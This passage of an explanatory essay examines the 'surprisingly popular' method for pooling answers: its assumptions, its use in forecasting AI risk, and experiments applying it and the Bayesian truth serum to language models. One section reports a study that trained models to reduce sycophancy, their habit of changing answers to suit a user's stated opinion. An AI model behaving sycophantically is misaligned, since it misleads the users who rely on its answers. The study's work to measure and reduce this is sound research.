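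Only one model with two kinds of evidence fits the numbers. In that model, the prior odds of yes to no are 5 to 12. In the yes world, 20% of people receive decisive evidence and vote yes, and in the no world nobody does. Those who vote no think there is a 25% chance they are in the yes world, so they predict that 0.25 × 20% = 5% of people will vote yes.

Without a common prior, the same figures have a more mundane explanation. Perhaps a fifth of respondents have accepted a bad argument that circulates in their part of the profession, and the others rarely meet them, so they underestimate how many there are. The majority is then right about the risk, but SP selects the minority's answer because more people hold it than the majority predicted.

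A simple way to tell these cases apart is to show people the result and ask again. In the common-prior model, someone who voted no would switch on learning that 20% had voted yes, because nobody votes yes when the true answer is no. If people who voted no merely say they hadn't realised so many others believed the answer was yes, they did not start from the assumptions that SP requires.

AI researchers and superforecasters probably don't share a prior. In one eight-week project, people sceptical of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, read and debated with people concerned about it, but the disagreement persisted. If the two groups had differed only in their private evidence, sharing it should have brought them much closer together. They seem to disagree about how to interpret the same evidence, such as how far to extrapolate a trend and how much weight to give an argument about machines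 that do not yet exist.

Supporters of SP can reply that majority vote is no more trustworthy. Prelec and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust a method that fails on simple problems even with ideal respondents, as majority vote does. This is a good reason not to treat the majority's answer as settled, but it doesn't show that SP is more accurate when respondents are far from ideal. When SP favours a minority answer, an organiser could still examine the minority's reasons rather than adopt its answer outright. It would also help to ask researchers and superforecasters to predict each group's vote separately, since a majority that misjudges only the other group's vote may not know that group well.

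### Who answers, and what they want

SP compares the share of respondents who give an answer with the average share respondents predicted, so a skewed sample can change the result. Suppose 20% of a profession would say yes and everyone predicts 25%. SP would return no in a survey of the whole profession. If people who would say yes are twice as likely to take part, they make up a third of the sample and SP returns yes.

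The NLP survey shows that this concern is realistic. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked or studied at universities, and 82% of academics agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Michael and colleagues note that the surprisingly high overall figure may partly reflect who answered. Inviting a random sample from a list of researchers would reduce the problem, though people could still decline.

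Respondents may also want to influence the outcome. Suppose 20% of respondents vote "yes" and predict that 20% will do so, while the other 80% predict 24%. The average prediction is about 23%, so "no" wins. If the "yes" voters instead predict zero, the average falls to 19% and "yes" wins, though no votes have changed. The majority can likewise overstate its predictions to help "no", and it has four times as many predictions to distort. Payments under the Bayesian truth serum are unlikely to deter someone who thinks that humanity's survival or a company's future is at stake. Votes can be insincere too. Michael and colleagues suspect that answers to their survey fell between sincere beliefs and signals of which camp a person belongs to.

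### What past AI forecasts could test

SP could be tested on forecasts of AI progress, a subject close to AI risk, because the outcomes of many of these forecasts are now known. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

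Some of the errors were large. Todd, who had joined a panel of forecasters in August 2025, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the score reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

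The ranking of groups has at least one exception. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. All three dates now look late, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concluded that AI had probably already caught up. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

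These results show that majorities of well-qualified people can be wrong about AI, which is the situation SP is meant for, but they don't show that SP would have done better. Consider the question "Will AI score above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026?" Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, would presumably have said no. SP could have returned yes only if some people said yes and the panel underestimated how many, so it couldn't have helped if nobody foresaw the result.

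A retrospective test would need questions with a fixed threshold and a known outcome, each respondent's vote, and each respondent's prediction of how a clearly defined group would vote. Researchers could derive the votes from a panel's probability forecasts, but not the predictions. They would have to find those in existing records, since anyone asked today already knows what happened. They would also need to know which respondents were researchers, superforecasters or members of the public, to check whether SP was identifying knowledge or just favouring one group.

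The choice of questions matters as much as their number. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd attributes many of his misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, the answers to fifty questions about benchmarks might all depend on whether the faster trend continued, and a rule that always chose the faster outcome would get nearly all of them right. A fair test would include questions where the cautious answer was correct, such as those about jobs and economic growth, and would compare SP with that crude rule as well as with majority vote.

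## Experiments with language models

Researchers have applied the idea behind SP to language models in three ways. Some poll several models and choose the SP answer. Others look for surprise in the probabilities that a single model gives to different answers, and still others reward surprisingly common answers while training a model. Polling several models is closest to the original method, which polls people, but so far SP has not reliably beaten majority vote in these polls.

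### Polling five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled five open-weight models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They asked each model every question 25 times, with some randomness in the sampling so that answers could differ, and pooled the 125 votes per question. In separate queries, they asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes.

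Each question had two possible answers. There were 100 factual questions, 100 about common sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The team compared SP with majority vote and with three rules that use confidence or predicted popularity. No rule consistently improved on a single answer from a model.

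The team also applied the rules to each model's 25 votes separately. SP and majority vote usually had similar accuracy:

| Model | Facts: majority | Facts: SP | Exam: majority | Exam: SP | Forecasts: majority | Forecasts: SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 60% | 29% | 29% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 80% | 80% | 12% | 11% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 80% | 82% | 9% | 8% | 45% | 50% |
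| Qwen3 32B | 77% | 76% | 25% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 70% | 72% | 20% | 25% | 52% | 52% |

This is probably because a model tends to give the same answer repeatedly. If 95% of its answers are yes and it predicts that 80% will be, yes is surprisingly popular, and SP agrees with the majority. The analysis also counted any unreadable prediction as 50%, which makes SP more likely to match the majority vote.

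On the common-sense questions, SP beat majority vote by 4 to 6 percentage points for three of the four models with results. But those three models were right 52% to 65% of the time on single answers and only 28% to 41% after voting, which could happen only if their votes were badly split on many questions. When votes are split, the most common answer should often change as sampling becomes more random, but it changed in only 1.5% of cases. A scoring error seems more likely, so this gain deserves little weight.

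### Reversed SP on Humanity's Last Exam

Reversed SP, a diagnostic that selects the opposite of the SP answer, was right on 80% of the 35 Humanity's Last Exam questions. SP was therefore right on only about 20%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The margin of error is wide with so few questions (roughly 64% to 90% for reversed SP), but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

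The choice of questions is a better explanation for why reversing the surprisingly popular (SP) algorithm's answers worked on this exam. The exam's makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which favours questions where models share a wrong answer. Reversing the majority vote of any one of the five models would have been right 71% to 91% of the time, so the result isn't specific to SP. Reversed SP was also no better than chance on the other question sets.

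Still, SP ought to help on these questions, because the majority is usually wrong. SP's failure suggests that the models did not include an informed minority.

In an appendix to the preprint, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contradict this account, writing that SP brought large gains on the exam and made the factual answers worse. The main text is more believable because the reversed-SP result implies the opposite, and the single-model results show changes of between −2 and +5 points on the exam. The lay summary of the ICML 2026 version, retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, keeps the overall conclusion that polling usually fails to make answers more truthful.

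### Why more votes add little

Language models fit SP's assumption of conditional independence poorly because they learn from overlapping text. They can all learn the same misconception if it is common online. On a set of mathematics problems, when more than one model made a mistake, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Models seem to agree because they share habits of response as well as knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35.

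The models were much better at predicting the vote than at judging whether they were right. SP needs both good predictions and some votes that reflect the truth. If every model believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and correctly predicts that the others will say so, comparing votes with predictions cannot reveal that the capital is Harrisburg.

Newer models also share errors. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models marked weak work too high and strong work too low, so averaging their marks did not remove the error. The study calls one of its pooling rules a variant of SP, but the rule does not test SP because it picks the mark with the highest average predicted probability and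 never compares predictions with actual votes.

Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested SP and several versions of the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) on 871 code-review items, with four language models as voters. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote, a statistically significant difference. The same pattern appeared on a further 150 questions from three general benchmarks.

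Compared with majority vote, the BTS versions reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and the chance of being right, by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes this to the way they shrink extreme confidence, which corrects overconfidence but also makes some answers wrong. The BTS versions could help decide which code a person should check, even if majority vote remains the better way to choose the answer.

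### AI forecasters in 2026

In the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, no pooling rule did better than chance on the forecasting questions. This result applies only to the five models tested, which answered without looking anything up. AI forecasting has since become far better than chance.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament from January to April 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Its team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the lead had been about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI forecasters are probably on par with superforecasters. According to Alexander, the best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems built by start-ups, and general-purpose models are about six months behind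 them. AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human baseline dates from 2024 and that sports or climate databases can answer some of the questions. It also suspects that leading systems may be copying prediction-market prices, as GPT-4.5's forecasts did almost exactly.

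Copying would matter for SP too, because a hundred bots that repeat one market price provide only one piece of evidence. Bots that search separately and find different evidence would be a much better test of SP than 25 answers from one model's memory.

Polling several models can help when there are past results to learn from. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 prediction-market questions. A simple statistical model learned to weight their answers from 160 questions with known outcomes. On the other 94, which all resolved after the language models' training data ended, this weighting beat every individual model and every standard average. The language models still did much worse than the market. The study did not test SP, which needs no past results.

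### Inferring predictions from past answers

In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), Ai, Pan and colleagues studied a form of SP that infers models' predictions from their answers instead of asking for them. The analyst gives all the models many questions and counts how often their answers coincide. If model A chooses option 1 in 70% of the cases where model B does, a vote by B for option 1 counts as a prediction that A has a 70% chance of choosing it too.

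The analyst also shuffles the options on every question, so that the right answer is equally likely to have any label. No label is then more popular than another overall, which removes the shared bias that SP corrects. On the capitals questions, that bias was people's tendency to say yes too readily, which their predictions reflected. Average agreement across many questions also contains no information about Philadelphia in particular, so a model that identifies Harrisburg as the capital cannot register a prediction that the others will get this question wrong.

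With two options, the formulas reduce this form of SP to a weighted vote. If xᵢ is the accuracy of model i, the weight of model j's vote is

1 − (2xⱼ − 1) × (the average of 2xᵢ − 1 over the other models).

Accurate models therefore have less influence on the result. An accurate model agrees with the others more often, so its vote for an answer adds more to the predicted share that the answer must exceed.

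Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP), the team's own method, uses the prediction each model would have made if it had given the other answer. This changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus, so accurate models count for more. The table shows the weights for the four models in the team's simulation and each rule's accuracy over 10,000 two-option questions.

| | Majority vote | SP | ISP |
|---|---|---|---|
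| Weight of model with 60% accuracy | 1 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Weight of model with 70% accuracy | 1 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Weight of model with 80% accuracy | 1 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Weight of model with 90% accuracy | 1 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Accuracy of the rule | 85.1% | 79.9% | 90.5% |

With these weights, the rules can give different answers only when the models split two against two, which happens on about 21% of questions. Majority vote then picks at random, while SP always chooses the answer given by the pair that includes the weakest model. ISP chooses the answer given by the strongest model's pair in two of the three possible splits. Even so, ISP scored only slightly higher than the best single model, which scored 90.3%.

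Ai and colleagues also prove that ISP ranks first, majority vote second and SP last by the expected margin by which votes for the right answer exceed each rule's benchmark. The proof assumes conditional independence and models that are no worse than random guessing. A larger margin does not always mean more correct answers. For example, when equally accurate models answer two-option questions, all three rules weight the votes equally and choose the same answer, although their margins differ.

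With four models, including GPT-4o, ISP beat majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on three real datasets. It helped little when models made the same mistake. On exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17% of the time and ISP 19%. A related method, which estimates each model's accuracy by using ISP's answers as an answer key, reached 25%.

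These results show that SP is a poor choice when the analyst infers predictions this way, but not whether it would work with models that can predict others' mistakes on a particular question.

### Surprise in one model's probabilities

An early attempt to use surprise needed only one model. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, scored each candidate answer as

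P(answer given the question) ÷ P(answer given only a question mark).

Goel gives the example of asking which Dutch city houses the government's headquarters. A model may favour Amsterdam because it is the best-known Dutch city. Without the question, The Hague is much less likely to appear than Amsterdam, so dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the question helps The Hague, the correct answer.

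The test used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, both now very old, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest gain was for LLaMA-2 7B, which was right 34% of the time when it chose the most probable answer and 58% when it chose the one with the highest ratio. Much of that gain may have come from offsetting a bias against longer answers, which have lower total probabilities. Adjusting for length alone raised accuracy to 54%. For the largest GPT-2 model, however, the length adjustment made no difference and the ratio added 16 points.

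The method did badly on some categories. On questions about misinformation, LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. The correct answer to these questions is often "I have no comment", and the question does little to make that answer more likely.

This ratio resembles SP's multiple-choice formula, which divides an answer's vote by its baseline. But Goel's baseline measures how common a phrase is in general, while SP's comes from how respondents expect others to answer the specific question.

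### Rewarding surprise in training

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) recount how later studies used peer prediction to evaluate free text and to get truthful answers from models without further training. They themselves used BTS as a training reward to try to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answers to suit the user's opinions.

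Each training prompt combined a true-or-false question with a user's opinion about it. The model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". BTS scored each response against all 64, including itself, without an answer key. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The main test used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 100 new questions. Adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% of the time after. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers with the same procedure gave a similar improvement, and a simpler method that also used correct answers did slightly better with about one eightieth of the computation.

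The effect was inconsistent across models. Three of the other four barely changed on this test when they only had to answer. Each configuration was trained only once. All five models resisted longer when a user repeatedly challenged them over several turns, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

Two runs collapsed onto a single answer. In one of them, the team rewarded surprisingly common answers but not accurate predictions. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses say "true" and all of them predict 50%. With natural logarithms, each "true" receives log(0.94 ÷ 0.5), or about +0.63, and each "false" receives −2.08, so training makes "true" even more common. A reward for accurate predictions would push the predictions towards 94% and remove most of this advantage. Without that reward, the model drifted to one answer and accuracy fell to about 50%. Once all the answers are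 the same, they all receive the same reward, so the rewards no longer push the model towards a different answer.

A collapsed model can look free of sycophancy because it never changes its answer. The other collapse happened when Phi-3 was trained with the full BTS reward. The team went back to an earlier version of the model, which they chose by its accuracy against the correct answers.

It is also unclear whether surprise caused the improvement. Rewarding prediction accuracy alone reduced answer changes by 14 points, and the full reward reduced them by 19, even though the prediction score does not depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues could not explain this. Another peer-prediction method, which gives a larger reward for matching another response when the answer is rare, reduced changes by 15 points without asking for predictions. Two methods that do not give larger rewards for rare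 answers brought no significant improvement, but their rewards were also noisier.

The reward reinforces the model's existing beliefs, so it can entrench a mistaken belief as firmly as a correct one.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models when reliable supervision is scarce. The method rewards an answer according to how well it helps predict another model's answer. It is related to BTS but does not use SP.
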